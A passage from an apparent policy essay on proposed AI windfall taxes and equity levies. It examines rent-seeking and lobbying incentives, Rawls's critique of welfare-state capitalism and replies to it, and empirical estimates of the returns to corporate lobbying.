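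Actual spending may be lower than these figures suggest. Henderson, in an encyclopedia entry on rent-seeking, reports that Tullock himself tentatively concluded in 1993 that democracies don't spend very much on it. The Cato Institute's notice for a book on the cost of transfers mentions the same puzzle: governments move huge amounts of wealth, yet researchers can find little spending on influencing where it goes. (The book's authors think their own figures are too low.)

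Low spending, though, can mean either that influence is cheap or that it works badly. In the original formula, a company facing a $5 billion tax could spend $70 million in either case. If k is $1 million, that spending leaves the tax with a 1 percent chance. If k is nearly $4.9 billion, the company soon stops spending because it gains so little, and the tax has a 99 percent chance. Only evidence on what lobbying achieves can show which case applies.

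### Taxes that politicians only threaten

Fred McChesney, a law professor and economist, argued that politicians sometimes propose a tax because companies will pay them to drop it, rather than because they want to collect it. His 1987 article, *Rent extraction and rent creation in the economic theory of regulation*, treats avoiding losses as just as much a reason to organize as winning favors. In a piece for the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, he explains that a company will make a deal as long as the payment is smaller than the loss it expects from the law. If a bill has a 2 percent chance of costing a company $5 billion, the company could rationally pay up to $100 million to get rid of it. The sponsor can also reintroduce the bill the following year.

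McChesney's examples include a 1982 law that made banks withhold tax from their customers' interest and dividends. The banking industry contributed millions of dollars to politicians, and Congress repealed the law a year later. In California, where people called such legislation "milker bills" and "juice bills", the oil industry spent $2.5 million between 1979 and 1982 to prevent a tax on oil shipped out of the state. McChesney writes that brewers regularly made campaign contributions and paid speaking fees because members of Congress kept talking about raising the beer tax, though they hadn't raised it in decades.

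These cases show that threatened industries pay, but they are much weaker evidence of what the politicians intended. A senator who wanted a tax but lost the vote while contributions to Congress rose sharply leaves much the same record as one who wanted the contributions all along. The explanation also fails if every threat is empty, because companies would eventually stop paying. But McChesney's argument doesn't require bad faith from the sponsors of the AI bills, since their colleagues can collect money from worried companies whether or not the sponsors are sincere.

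McChesney also expects companies to respond by investing less, or by moving their money into assets that are harder for politicians to threaten. A windfall tax that never passes could therefore do some of the same harm as a badly designed tax while raising no revenue.

### Favors that are worth less after tax

A profit tax takes part of whatever a company gains from other political favors. Suppose a ban on a rival's chips would bring a company an extra $100 million in profit, and getting the ban would cost $60 million in lobbying. With no tax, the company would come out $40 million ahead. A 50 percent windfall tax would leave it with $50 million of the extra profit, which is less than the cost of the lobbying, so it would not lobby for the ban. More generally, if a favor adds V to profit, a tax at rate t leaves the company with (1 − t)V.

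The public may gain more from this than the company loses. Stigler observed that politically powerful industries usually ask for protection from competitors instead of cash, because new firms would enter the industry and claim a share of the cash. His example was the limit on oil imports. He estimated that it cost consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash just as attractive.

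The effect depends on whether the company can deduct lobbying from its taxable profit. Suppose the tax rate is 50% and $60 million of lobbying would win a favor worth $100 million before tax. If the company can deduct the lobbying, it pays $30 million after tax for a favor worth $50 million after tax. It still lobbies, because the tax reduces its gain from $40 million to $20 million but doesn't eliminate it.

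American law denies the deduction for most of what people usually mean by lobbying. Section 162(e) of the tax code denies it for spending on influencing legislation and on political campaigns. The IRS's *Nondeductible lobbying and political expenditures* also lists attempts to sway the public on elections, legislation or referendums, and direct communication with "covered" executive branch officials to influence their official actions. Congress removed an exception for local legislation in 2017, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, which affects companies that want a city council's help with a data center.

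But the covered officials are people like the president and cabinet members. They don't include most agency staff, so a company can generally deduct what it spends on persuading the staff of a tax or safety agency to write a technical rule in its favor. A profit tax would therefore make lobbying Congress less attractive but have little effect on efforts to shape the detailed rules that officials write later. Lawmakers would also have to make sure that section 162(e) applied to a windfall tax.

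Most of the other AI taxes would do less to discourage favor-seeking. At its starting rate, Casar's tax would usually take only 3 cents of each extra dollar of AI revenue. Under Sanders's equity levy, the public would own half the company, so it would receive half the gain from any favor but also bear half the cost of the lobbying. Spending $60 million on lobbying to make $100 million would still be profitable for the company as a whole.

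A profit tax also leaves the company with less cash, but that probably matters less. Stigler notes that if political action is an investment, a group's income matters as a source of funds only when the group can't easily raise money elsewhere. The formula for x* therefore includes the company's liability but not its bank balance. The $450 million in the first example is less than 1 percent of Nvidia's profit in its latest quarter. Managers with less cash might still spend it more carefully.

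### Rivals and beneficiaries

Other groups may want the tax to survive. Stigler found that railroads had sometimes clearly helped write the rules for trucks. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served only one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so would compete with trains. AI companies have similar conflicts. Data center operators have a reason to prefer Casar's tax, and model developers have a reason to prefer Wyden's. Nvidia might prefer either to a tax on excess profits. Smaller companies could support a tax with a threshold high enough to spare them.

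Small firms often do well when politicians divide up benefits. Under the oil import limits of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of the oil they processed each day, while the largest received quotas equal to only 3.8 percent.

In *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (Becker, 1983), the outcome of this kind of contest depends partly on how good each group is at applying pressure and partly on the tax's deadweight cost, the loss it causes beyond the money it raises. If a tax costs a company $1.50 for every dollar the government receives, the company has more reason to fight it than if it costs a dollar. A windfall tax that falls only on rent has no such extra cost, so it should provoke less resistance per dollar raised than a tax that stops useful investment.

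The evidence only partly supports applying this to AI. In *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, Becker and Mulligan (2003) compared a broad sample of countries from 1973 to 1990 and found larger governments where taxes were broad and fairly flat. They attribute this to weaker resistance from taxpayers. A windfall tax may be efficient, but it is narrow and steep, so their result doesn't clearly count in its favor.

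In the model, spending by the tax's supporters raises k. If unions, rival companies and organizations that hope to receive the revenue spend $50 million defending the tax, k rises from $50 million to $100 million. A company that owes $5 billion responds by raising its spending from $450 million to $607 million. The tax's chance of survival then rises from 10 to 14 percent, instead of the 18 percent it would reach if the company didn't respond.

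Real groups may not react to each other so neatly. Ando's *Do interest groups compete?* studied the pressure that groups applied over additions to the US list of endangered species. The groups responded to their own costs and benefits, but the results did not support the idea that pressure from one group changes how much another applies. Although this is a guess, companies facing a multibillion-dollar tax probably watch their opponents more closely than most groups in disputes over endangered species do.

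Timing also puts supporters at a disadvantage. The companies already know roughly what they would lose. The nonprofits and local governments that would receive grants under Casar's bill are few enough to organize, but they can't be sure of getting anything until the program exists.

### Lobbying with and without the tax

The same model can cover both the new spending against the tax and the reduced spending on other favors. Suppose a company has $10 billion of excess profit and faces a 50 percent windfall tax, so it owes $5 billion. It is also seeking other favors, each worth $5 billion in profit before the tax. Lobbying for them works as well as lobbying against the tax did in the first example, so without a windfall tax the company would spend $450 million on each. It can't deduct any of its lobbying spending.

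The company will cut its other lobbying only slightly if it expects to defeat the tax. With a 10 percent chance of paying a 50 percent tax, it expects to lose only 5 percent of what each favor is worth. The table shows how its spending changes as the tax becomes harder to defeat.

| Chance the tax survives | Spending against the tax | Change in spending on each other favor | Number of other favors needed for total spending to fall |
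|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 million | −$13 million | 36 |
| 50% | $1.25 billion | −$67 million | 19 |
| 90% | $450 million | −$129 million | 4 |
| 100%, whatever the company spends | Nothing | −$146 million | 1 |

Few companies can be seeking 19 favors that are each worth as much as avoiding a windfall tax. If lobbyists have a fair chance of defeating the tax, total spending on influence almost certainly rises. It also rises when a bill is a serious threat but never passes, because the company pays to stop it and no tax reduces the value of other favors. If the company can do nothing about the tax, total spending falls. If the tax would be hard but not impossible to defeat, the effect depends on how many other favors the company wants, what they are worth and whether it can deduct the cost of pursuing them, and outsiders are unlikely to know all of this.

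This is why the lobbying that follows a tax should be compared with the lobbying that would have happened anyway. Even if nobody had proposed a windfall tax, AI companies would still want things from government, including the equipment write-offs that already save them billions. Suppose the tax has a 90 percent chance and a company is pursuing three other favors. The company would spend $450 million fighting the tax but cut its other lobbying by $388 million, so the tax would add only $62 million to its total lobbying. An observer who saw only the $450 million might blame the tax for all of it.

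A total in dollars can still mislead, because some lobbying does more harm than other lobbying. If a company spends $100 million less on weakening safety tests and $150 million more on fighting a tax, its total rises, but the public might well be better off. The total can also understate the harm, because a lobbying office set up to fight a tax can work on safety rules the following year at little extra cost, which the table leaves out. In the model in *Investing in Influence*, lobbying that persuades people, at several levels of government, systematically moves policy away from what the majority wants. A company that learned how to do this while fighting a tax could keep doing it afterwards.

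The comparison should also include revenue. Even with a 10 percent chance of survival, the $5 billion tax has an expected yield of $500 million, to be weighed against $450 million of lobbying and any damage the campaign does to other laws. None of the AI bills has become law, so for now they give companies a reason to spend money on stopping them without raising revenue or reducing the value of any other favor.

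## Rawls's case against relying on redistribution, and the replies

Even a windfall tax that no lobbyist could weaken would leave the same people owning the taxed companies. The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) saw this as a basic flaw in any system that lets a few people own most of the capital and then taxes them to help everyone else. Many readers took his best-known book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), as a defense of the welfare state. According to Edmundson's *Fair Value of Political Liberty and Ownership of the Means of Production* (2014), Rawls accepted some of the blame for this reading. In *Justice as Fairness: A Restatement* (2001), he said plainly that a capitalist welfare state could not meet his standard of justice.

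### Rawls's argument

Rawls proposed principles that he thought people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Everyone should have the same basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and the right to vote. People with similar talent and motivation should have similar prospects, whatever their background. Any remaining inequalities should benefit the worst-off as much as possible, a rule he called the difference principle. The liberties come first, so a government can't trade them for economic growth.

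Rawls gave the political liberties extra protection. He held that equally able and motivated citizens should have roughly equal political influence, whatever their wealth, and called this the fair value of the political liberties. He didn't require the same for freedom of religion, because one congregation can build a cathedral without stopping another from praying. Room for political participation is limited, so people with more money can crowd out people with less.

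Welfare-state capitalism is his name for a system that leaves capital in few hands and supports the poor through transfers, such as unemployment benefits. Rawls didn't set out his case against it in numbered steps, but it comes to this:

1. A just society gives equally able and motivated citizens roughly equal political influence, and doesn't trade this away for higher incomes.
2. Welfare-state capitalism lets a small group own most of the productive capital, even when benefits are generous.
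3. People who own far more than others can turn their wealth into political influence, and can use that influence to protect their position.
4. Transfers don't give the poor comparable influence, and no other rules in such a system make up the difference.
5. Welfare-state capitalism therefore fails to give citizens roughly equal political influence, however generous the transfers are.

Suppose 1,000 people own all of a country's AI companies, which make $600 billion a year in profit. The government takes half and divides it among 300 million citizens, who receive $1,000 each. The owners keep an average of $300 million each. If everyone spends 1 percent of this income on politics, an ordinary citizen spends $10 and an owner spends $3 million. The two groups spend the same in total, but 1,000 people can organize far more easily than 300 million. The owners also continue to decide where the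 companies build and whom they hire.

Rawls offered reasoning rather than data for the link between wealth and influence. In *A Theory of Justice*, he wrote that the better-off would probably "acquire a preponderant weight in settling social questions", at least where their interests agree. Voting rights don't correct this, because parties that depend on private money seldom propose reforms that would correct it. Edmundson calls this tendency the fact of domination and stresses that it is self-reinforcing, since wealth brings influence, which brings more wealth. Rawls later described the tendency as common sense.

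The *Restatement* also gives a shorter argument that welfare-state capitalism won't achieve equal political influence. Rawls assumed that a system won't achieve a goal it doesn't pursue, and he defined welfare-state capitalism as a system that doesn't pursue this one. The argument doesn't apply to a welfare state that does pursue it, so the claims about the effects of concentrated wealth matter more.

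Rawls compared five economic systems and thought two could be just. One is property-owning democracy, a term he took from the economist James Meade for a market system in which capital and skills are in many hands from the start. The other is liberal socialism, in which the public owns the means of production but firms still compete and people choose their own jobs. Rawls thought the choice between them should depend on a country's history and traditions. Williamson and O'Neill, in *Property-Owning Democracy and the Demands of Justice*, complain that scholars still rarely treat property-owning democracy as an integral part of his theory.

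### What Huang and Manning add

Predistribution means spreading assets, skills and bargaining power before people earn market incomes, rather than correcting those incomes afterwards. Vogel and Malhotra (2025), in *The Predistribution Solution*, contrast it with redistribution, which takes from some people and gives to others. The line is blurry, because funding schools also takes money from some people to benefit others. Roughly, a grant that trains a 20-year-old as an electrician is predistribution, and a check for the same amount after she loses her job is redistribution.

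Saffron Huang and Sam Manning have applied the idea to AI. Huang co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which published their first essay, and now works at Anthropic. Manning works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. In *Predistribution over Redistribution*, they object that by the time the Windfall Clause takes effect, the company's owners might be powerful enough to overturn the contract, get around it or ignore it.

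In *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth* (Noema, 2025), Huang and Manning extend the objection to cover taxes and basic income. They write that by the time governments turn to such measures, those who control the AI economy "may be powerful enough to evade meaningful taxation".

They draw on Rawls openly in the Noema article, but several of their claims are their own. Rawls described a lasting defect of one kind of society and set no deadline for fixing it. Huang and Manning think AI could concentrate power so quickly that governments would miss their chance. They also expect ordinary people to lose bargaining power. A company that needs few workers has less reason to compromise with them, and a government that lives on AI revenue has less need of its citizens as taxpayers. They worry about poor countries becoming permanently dependent on rich ones, while Rawls designed property-owning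 democracy for a single society. (They also say that Rawls ranked it above every form of socialism, which he did not.)

Some of these additions need more support. Huang and Manning suggest, without showing why, that welfare-state capitalism might lack the backing to fund itself if 15 percent of people lost their jobs or earned less. Job losses on that scale would shrink the revenue from taxes on wages, but they would also give millions of voters a reason to demand benefits.

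Their historical examples also raise a problem for their argument, because a government strong enough to break up a company could probably tax it. They note that the American government broke up the Bell telephone system, whose revenue had peaked at about 0.4 percent of world output, and that Britain nationalized the East India Company. They think governments would probably do something similar to an AI company before it owed much under the Windfall Clause. At its latest pace, Nvidia's revenue is $463 billion a year, which is also about 0.4 percent of world output. But Bell provided most of America's telephone service, so the same share of world output probably gave it more power at home.

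The objection that these measures come too late also applies to some more than others. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the Windfall Clause so that a company signs before it is powerful and pays later, so the danger is that the clause won't be enforced. A windfall tax with a lower threshold could apply to Nvidia now, but it would collect little from model builders until they made steady profits, and by then they might be much harder to tax. An equity levy could take shares from them before then.

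Huang and Manning say redistribution may be necessary, and the Noema article lists taxes on AI profits and transfers of company shares as ways to pay for a national fund. One of their models is Norway, which taxes oil at 78 percent and puts the money in a fund that supports social programs. Their preferred future therefore depends partly on the kind of tax they fear powerful companies will evade.

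Both they and Rawls argue mainly that the owners will have too much influence with or without a tax, rather than that a tax increases lobbying. The claim that a tax gives companies a new reason to seek influence comes from public choice theory, where Tullock counted the cost of resisting transfers and McChesney described industries paying to avoid threatened taxes. Among the philosophers who have debated Rawls's proposals, Kevin Vallier comes closest to making this claim, but he directs it against property-owning democracy.

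### Taxes that shrink fortunes

Rawls himself favored substantial taxes on estates, inheritances and gifts, which O'Neill, in *Liberty, Equality and Property-Owning Democracy*, lists among the main features of the system Rawls wanted. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls explained that such taxes are meant to prevent concentrations of power, not to raise revenue. By that standard, an AI tax's effect on the owners' fortunes matters at least as much as the revenue it raises.

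A lasting tax on profit reduces an owner's wealth as well as income. The data center that cost $100 million earns $40 million a year, so it is worth $400 million if investors require a 10 percent return. A 50 percent tax on rent reduces its yearly profit to $25 million and its value to $250 million. The owner loses $150 million in wealth as soon as investors believe the tax will last, whatever the government does with the revenue. But the owner keeps full control of the data center, which is still worth two and a half times what it cost to build.

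How the government spends the money also matters. Unemployment benefits help people pay the rent but usually leave them with no more capital than before, whereas training and shares give them something that can earn an income. The table compares several possibilities.

| Measure | Owners' wealth | Control of the company | What other people gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall tax spent on benefits | Falls | Same owners | Income |
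| Windfall tax spent on training | Falls | Same owners | Skills |
| Sanders's equity levy | Falls by about half | Existing owners and a public fund | Dividends and public services |
| Equity levy, with the shares given to citizens | Falls by about half | Existing owners and citizens | Capital and votes |
| Inheritance tax spent on grants to young adults | Falls when owners die | Heirs, or whoever buys their shares | Capital |

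Rawls's argument is strongest against a windfall tax spent entirely on benefits, but even then it shows only that the tax is not enough. The tax would still leave the owners with less money and other citizens with more.

Rawls did fear that people who depended on transfers for years would feel left out and withdraw from public life. O'Neill adds that recipients may come to see themselves as passive beneficiaries instead of equals. If so, fewer citizens would be active enough to oppose the companies, although the companies would have no new reason to lobby. Casar's bill might avoid some of this harm because it pays for jobs.

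Rawls's argument for sharing out ownership doesn't address the political influence that the company itself would keep. If every American owned an equal share of Nvidia, fewer billionaires would be able to finance candidates, but the company would have the same cash, lobbyists and technical knowledge. Its managers would still want favorable export rules. About 340 million shareholders would profit from those rules, and few would have any reason to study what the managers were doing. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) treats sharing AI's profits and sharing control over AI as separate goals, and a program could achieve either without the other.

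Spreading the technology itself brings another risk, which a cash dividend avoids. Huang and Manning suggest pooling computing power between countries and supporting open-source AI, but Seger and colleagues warn that wide access can help people misuse a system. For example, a tool for discovering drugs can also find new toxins.

### Keeping wealth out of politics

O'Neill accepts that wealth buys influence in today's democracies but doubts that this is inevitable. Perhaps a country could leave capital in few hands and still protect its politics, for example by limiting campaign contributions and funding parties publicly. Rawls himself recommended such rules in reply to the Marxist charge that equal political rights mean little when some people are far richer than others. If these rules would work in a property-owning democracy, Rawls needs to explain why they would fail in a welfare state.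 The law also decides what owners may do with their property, so it could forbid companies to spend money on politics. O'Neill concludes that this part of Rawls's case is "to some degree incomplete".

O'Neill still thinks Rawls was right to prefer property-owning democracy, but for a different reason. He imagines a society in which a small elite makes every major investment decision. The government could tax and transfer until everyone had the same income, yet the elite would still decide what jobs existed and how people worked. He bases his case on the difference principle, which for Rawls covers power and self-respect as well as money. By the same reasoning, a dividend from AI profits would give workers no say over which of their jobs a company automated.

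Edmundson has less faith in rules meant to keep wealth out of politics. He expects the rich to oppose them, weaken them and influence the judges who interpret them. He cites Supreme Court decisions from 1976 to 2014 that limited how far American legislatures could regulate political money.

Edmundson's conclusion is more radical than Rawls's. He thinks property-owning democracy would eventually have the same problem, because it also lets some people own more than others. He wants the constitution to guarantee public ownership of the largest productive assets, while leaving small businesses private. He thinks leaving this to a legislature would be unsafe, because by the time a legislature decided, people would know what they had to gain or lose.

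O'Neill is right that Rawls can't count on campaign rules in one system and ignore them in the other. Edmundson has the better case about the United States, where the courts have already blocked some of those rules. But if the wealthy can influence judges, they can also influence how judges read a clause on public ownership. Edmundson replies that such a clause would be easier to police, because anyone can check who owns a company, while political influence is hard to measure. This is also a reason to prefer Sanders's simple claim to half the shares over a tax on a disputed measure of excess profit.

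Public ownership has its own danger, because it gives officials more power. Rawls saw this and wrote that legislators and parties in a liberal socialist country would need independence from the bureaucracy.

### A state strong enough to spread ownership

Vallier, a political philosopher sympathetic to free markets, argues that Rawls's remedy would encourage regulatory capture. In *Property-Owning Democracy is Unworkable* (2012), a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he criticizes the version that O'Neill and Thad Williamson defend. It gives individuals a right to a share of society's capital and local communities a right to enough capital to sustain themselves. Vallier thinks this would require large agencies to monitor who owns what and move capital around.

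Vallier gives the example of Reba, who runs a small business and has just accumulated enough capital to attract the agencies' attention. Her workers may have complained that their share of the business is too small, or a competitor may have reported her for buying equipment. Officials could now take part of what she has built, so she has a strong reason to get friendly people appointed to the local board. When officials have that much power over every business, he writes, "the incentives for regulatory capture are huge".

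He also sees problems in a society where everyone obeys the law. People would have less reason to build up capital if they expected to lose it above some limit. Officials would struggle to decide where capital should go, because their interventions would distort the prices that normally guide investors.

Vallier compares this with a market economy that helps the poor through a negative income tax, a payment that tops up low incomes. Companies can plan around a single, predictable program. He expects more capture from a program that spreads ownership than from one that transfers cash, which is almost the opposite of Huang and Manning's view.

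O'Neill and Williamson answer parts of this. *Property-Owning Democracy is Unjust, Free-Market Fairness is Not*, a post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, quotes them as accepting a general right to run a small business, which should give Reba some protection. In another post on the site, Vallier also reports that they seem to expect little need for coercion, because citizens who saw widespread ownership as a matter of justice would mostly consent to it. That may be true once the system is well established, but it is little help with AI companies, whose owners have not agreed to such a system.

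A more convincing answer is that governments can spread ownership without a board that investigates Reba. O'Neill discusses a proposal by Bruce Ackerman and Anne Alstott to give every young adult $80,000, funded by heavy inheritance taxes. Officials would have to value estates, and rich families would lobby for carve-outs, but nobody would have to judge whether a particular business owned too much. About four million Americans reach adulthood each year, so the grants would cost around $320 billion annually, more than Nvidia earns at its current pace.

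However, O'Neill points out that under this simple scheme, large inequalities could reappear within each generation after the government paid out the grants. To prevent this, the government would need to keep intervening, which would bring it closer to relying on the powerful agencies that worry Vallier.

Vallier also complains, in a chapter for Libertarianism.org, that Rawls counted the real failings of capitalism, including rule by the wealthy, but assumed that his preferred systems would work as intended. The complaint is fair, and Rawls admits in the *Restatement* that he leaves questions of corruption and competence aside. But Vallier's own comparison has the opposite imbalance. He describes in detail how self-interested people would corrupt a property-owning democracy but says little about how rich owners would treat the negative income tax they had to finance.

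Assuming people are equally selfish in both systems, the difference is that a welfare state has a few very rich owners, while a property-owning democracy has many smaller owners and more powerful officials. Olson's reasoning suggests that the smaller owners would find it harder to organize. But small businesses can lobby well, as when the smallest American oil refiners won the most generous import quotas. Vallier says he doesn't need to prove his assumptions empirically, and Rawls left such questions to political sociology, so their dispute can't settle which system would suffer more from capture.

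### Why owners would fight for their shares

Companies would probably resist losing ownership at least as hard as losing income. For the $400 million data center, the windfall tax costs the owner $150 million in today's money, and a levy of half the shares costs $200 million. In the earlier lobbying model, where spending $50 million halves a measure's chance of survival, the owner would spend $37 million fighting the tax, leaving it a 58 percent chance of surviving, and $50 million fighting the levy, leaving it a 50 percent chance. The levy also takes half the votes, which many founders would value more than the money.

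Huang and Manning write that predistribution "sidesteps the political resistance" that defeats large-scale redistribution. Their American examples are the 1944 GI Bill, which gave veterans education, housing and business loans, the spread of primary schools and the founding of land-grant colleges. These examples show that a government can invest in people's skills on a large scale, but because none of them took a company away from its owners, they are weak evidence about whether a government could take shares in Nvidia.

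Acting early should reduce resistance, because owners have less to lose before a company succeeds. It is too late for that in chips and cloud computing, and it may be too late for model builders, even though most are still losing money. Investors have put well over $100 billion into Anthropic because they expect large profits, and they would fight to keep their claim on those profits.

Defenders of predistribution can also argue that a transfer of ownership has to pass only once, whereas any later legislature can repeal a tax. A tax with a 5 percent chance of repeal each year has about a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years. After a transfer, millions of citizens would have shares to defend. But many of them might sell. Edmundson notes that keeping private holdings equal would require restrictions on sales, loans and gifts, and a large bureaucracy to enforce them.

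Another way to reduce resistance is to offer companies something in return. Huang and Manning imagine a trucking company that gives shares to a public fund in exchange for regulatory approval of its driverless trucks. The company might well agree, but the bargain would give officials a financial reason to approve trucks that weren't safe. If they did, the public would have gained the shares by letting the company capture the safety rules.

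O'Neill treats Rawls's proposals as separate policies that a government can adopt one at a time and combine with an ordinary welfare state, so reform need not wait for a single decisive fight over ownership. The government could begin by limiting money in politics or taxing large inheritances, and turn to company shares once the owners had less influence. But owners who expect to lose their shares once they lose their influence have good reason to fight the first reform as hard as the last.

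## What lobbying has bought, and what AI firms spend on it

How hard AI companies fight a tax will depend partly on what they think lobbying can achieve. Estimates of the return on lobbying range from almost nothing to $220 for every dollar spent. The $220 figure is the best known, but it comes from a single successful campaign.

### Companies that lobby and companies that don't

*Lobbying and Taxes* (Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons, 2009) covers every American company with public financial statements. It compares each company's lobbying spending in one year with its effective tax rate, the share of its profit that it paid in tax, in the next. For the average company that lobbied, a 1 percent increase in lobbying spending went with a tax rate 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points lower.

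These figures are far too large to take literally. The federal corporate rate was 35 percent at the time, so they imply that a company paying the full rate could have escaped the tax by raising its lobbying budget by 22 to 70 percent. If that worked, hardly any large company would still pay the tax. *Lobbying and Taxes* also describes the cost of these tax breaks to the government as modest.

A more basic problem is that companies that lobby are unusual. Fewer than 10 percent of listed companies have ever filed a federal lobbying report (Nagaraj 2026, *Corporate Shadow Lobbying*). Those that do are often large multinationals, which can book profits in low-tax countries and employ teams of tax specialists. They would probably pay lower tax rates even if their lobbyists achieved nothing.

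Looking at tax rates a year later doesn't solve this. Suppose a company decides to build several data centers. It hires lobbyists to help with permits and power connections, and the following year it deducts the cost of the equipment from its taxable profit. Its tax rate falls after its lobbying rises, even though it never lobbied on tax.

A recent report from Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, found that the 88 corporations that paid no federal income tax in 2025 had spent nearly $852 million on politics over three election cycles, or almost $10 million per company. The group describes a cycle in which corporations spend money to win policies that then return the money to them, but showing this would require a comparison with similar companies that did pay tax.

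### The $220 return

American companies used to owe US tax on most foreign profits only when they brought the money home, so many of them left it abroad. The American Jobs Creation Act of 2004 temporarily let them bring it back at a maximum rate of 5.25 percent instead of 35 percent. The drugmaker Eli Lilly reported spending $8.52 million on lobbying for the change and saved more than $2 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor (2009).

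Alexander, Mazza and Scholz, in *Measuring Rates of Return for Lobbying Expenditures*, calculated a return of more than $220 per dollar for companies that lobbied for the tax holiday. The blog post *$283M Lobbying Cost; $62B Benefit; ROI = 22,000%* (2009) puts the totals at $283 million spent on lobbying and $62 billion in benefits. Alexander said in an interview carried by the radio station WFIT (2012) that she was so surprised by the result that she checked the calculation 20 times.

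The division is correct, but it counts the whole tax saving as a result of lobbying. Congress gave the holiday to every company with profits abroad, including those that hadn't lobbied, so a company's spending could only make the law more likely to pass. If Congress would have passed the law anyway, the lobbying earned nothing. If all the lobbying together raised the chance of passage from 50 to 60 percent, its expected return was a tenth of the $62 billion, or about $22 per dollar spent.

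Congress also had other reasons to act. The European Union had imposed tariffs in March 2004 because of an illegal American export subsidy. Repealing the subsidy would save the Treasury about $50 billion, and companies competed to suggest tax breaks that could use the money. More than 50 multinationals formed a coalition to lobby for the holiday, exporters with little money abroad lobbied for help with manufacturing at home, and both groups got something.

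Chen, Gunny and Ramanna (2014), in *Return on political investment in the American Jobs Creation Act of 2004*, tried to isolate lobbying about the holiday. They measured the increase in political spending between the 2001–2002 and 2003–2004 Congresses at 511 politically active companies with foreign operations. They estimated how much of each company's increase was connected with the holiday from its finances and the politics of the member of Congress who had received the most money from it. A company with a conservative ally should have needed less lobbying, since conservatives already favored lower taxes. They then checked whether companies with a larger estimated holiday-related increase brought more money home.

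For the median company, an extra $1 million of lobbying was associated with $32.35 million in tax savings. That is about a seventh of the earlier ratio, and Chen and colleagues designed their method to give an upper limit. The method compares companies that all had access to the same tax break, so it can't measure how much lobbying changed the odds of getting it. It also assumes that the ally's politics had no other connection with how much money the company brought home, which is hard to verify.

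Both studies may also overstate the savings, because a company could have left its profits abroad and postponed the American tax for years. Without the 5.25 percent rate, such a company would often have paid nothing in 2005, rather than 35 percent.

Even a perfect estimate for 2004 wouldn't give the average return on lobbying. If 100 campaigns cost $1 million each, and one wins a tax break worth $220 million while the others win nothing, the winner's return is $220 per dollar but the return across all 100 is $2.20. Researchers can easily study the winner because it produces a law and a visible tax saving. Mazza told The Christian Science Monitor that nobody knows whether the 2004 result is typical.

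In 2011, Apple, Cisco, Google and Microsoft joined other companies in a campaign for a second tax holiday. They spent $760,000 on it and gave up in March 2012, when they saw that Congress had little interest.

### What an ordinary lobbying effort achieves

A study that includes failures is a better guide to the average return from lobbying. *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) followed 538 energy policies, such as tax credits for solar power, that members of Congress put into bills in 2007 and 2008. Congress enacted 45 of them. Kang tracked policies rather than whole bills because a failed bill's contents can reappear elsewhere, as when Congress moved a solar tax credit into the 2008 bank bailout.

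Energy companies and trade associations spent about $608 million on lobbying in those two years, but their reports don't show how much went to each policy. Kang therefore built a model in which coal, oil and gas, nuclear and renewable energy companies compete for influence, and each group spends until another dollar would bring it less than a dollar of expected benefit. She used the groups' total spending and the policies' outcomes to estimate how much lobbying mattered.

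The lobbying changed a policy's chance of becoming law by an average of only 0.05 percentage points. A group that faced no opposition would have had to spend at least $3 million to change the chance by 1.2 points. Competing groups canceled out a fifth of each other's direct effects. Yet the average return was between 137 and 152 percent, because a typical policy was worth more than $500 million to a group. A 1.2-point change in the chance of gaining $500 million is worth $6 million.

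If lobbying against a tax works about as well as it did on the policies Kang studied, $3 million spent against a $5 billion tax would be worth $60 million to the company that owed it. In the earlier formula, where k is the spending that cuts a tax's chance of survival to one half, this implies a k of about $250 million. The company would then do best to spend almost $870 million, leaving the tax with a 22 percent chance. But this extrapolates from a few million dollars to sums hundreds of times larger, and Kang's policies weren't windfall taxes. The calculation is more useful for ruling out the extremes, in which a few million dollars defeats any tax or lobbying hardly matters.

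More than 70 percent of the policies in Kang's data never reached the floor of the House or Senate. A company that opposes a windfall tax therefore starts with a large advantage, and some of the bills its lobbyists take credit for defeating would have failed anyway.

Kang's estimates leave out some effects of lobbying. In a London School of Economics blog article, she points out that lobbying can shape which proposals Congress considers, and that the mere presence of well-funded groups may keep some policies off the agenda (Kang, 2015). Her data would not include a windfall tax that a senator dropped before writing the bill.

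The return on lobbying also depends on access to the legislators who control spending. *Academic Earmarks and the Returns to Lobbying* examines universities that lobbied for earmarks, which are funds Congress sets aside for named recipients. Universities not represented on the House or Senate committees that control spending had a return of about zero. Those represented on the Senate committee got $11 to $17 per dollar spent on lobbying, and those represented on the House committee got $20 to $36. Kang thinks such estimates may be too high, because the method assumes that a university would get nothing if it didn't lobby and ignores competition between universities.

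If tax lobbying works similarly, AI companies will care a great deal about who sits on the tax-writing committees. Wyden, the sponsor of the data center tax, is likely to lead the Senate's tax-writing committee when Democrats take control in January.

### Why companies don't spend more

If a company really earned $220, or even $32, on an extra dollar of lobbying, it should keep spending more, so it is puzzling that companies spend so little. Tullock drew attention to the small sums in 1972. In 2003, Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder compared the few hundred million dollars that corporate campaign committees gave in each election cycle with the billions of dollars in a farm bill. They concluded that the contributions were too small for companies to be treating them as an investment (recounted in Bombardini and Trebbi, *The Political Power of Firms*, 2025).

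This is partly because these committees face strict legal limits on what they can give each candidate. Companies also have other ways to gain influence. Bombardini and Trebbi added up lobbying, campaign contributions, charitable gifts with a political purpose, the value of connections to officials and the votes a company can mobilize among its employees. For large American companies in the S&P 500, the total averaged $7 million in 2015–2016, or about 0.05 percent of revenue. The median company's total was $2.6 million, while the median chief executive was paid $9.9 million.

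These sums are larger than campaign contributions alone but still tiny compared with spending on research or marketing, each of which typically takes 5 to 10 percent of revenue. At Nvidia's latest revenue pace, 0.05 percent would be about $230 million a year. Nvidia reported spending $1.25 million on lobbying in the second quarter of 2026, a rate of $5 million a year. The comparison is rough because the $230 million would cover much more than lobbying.

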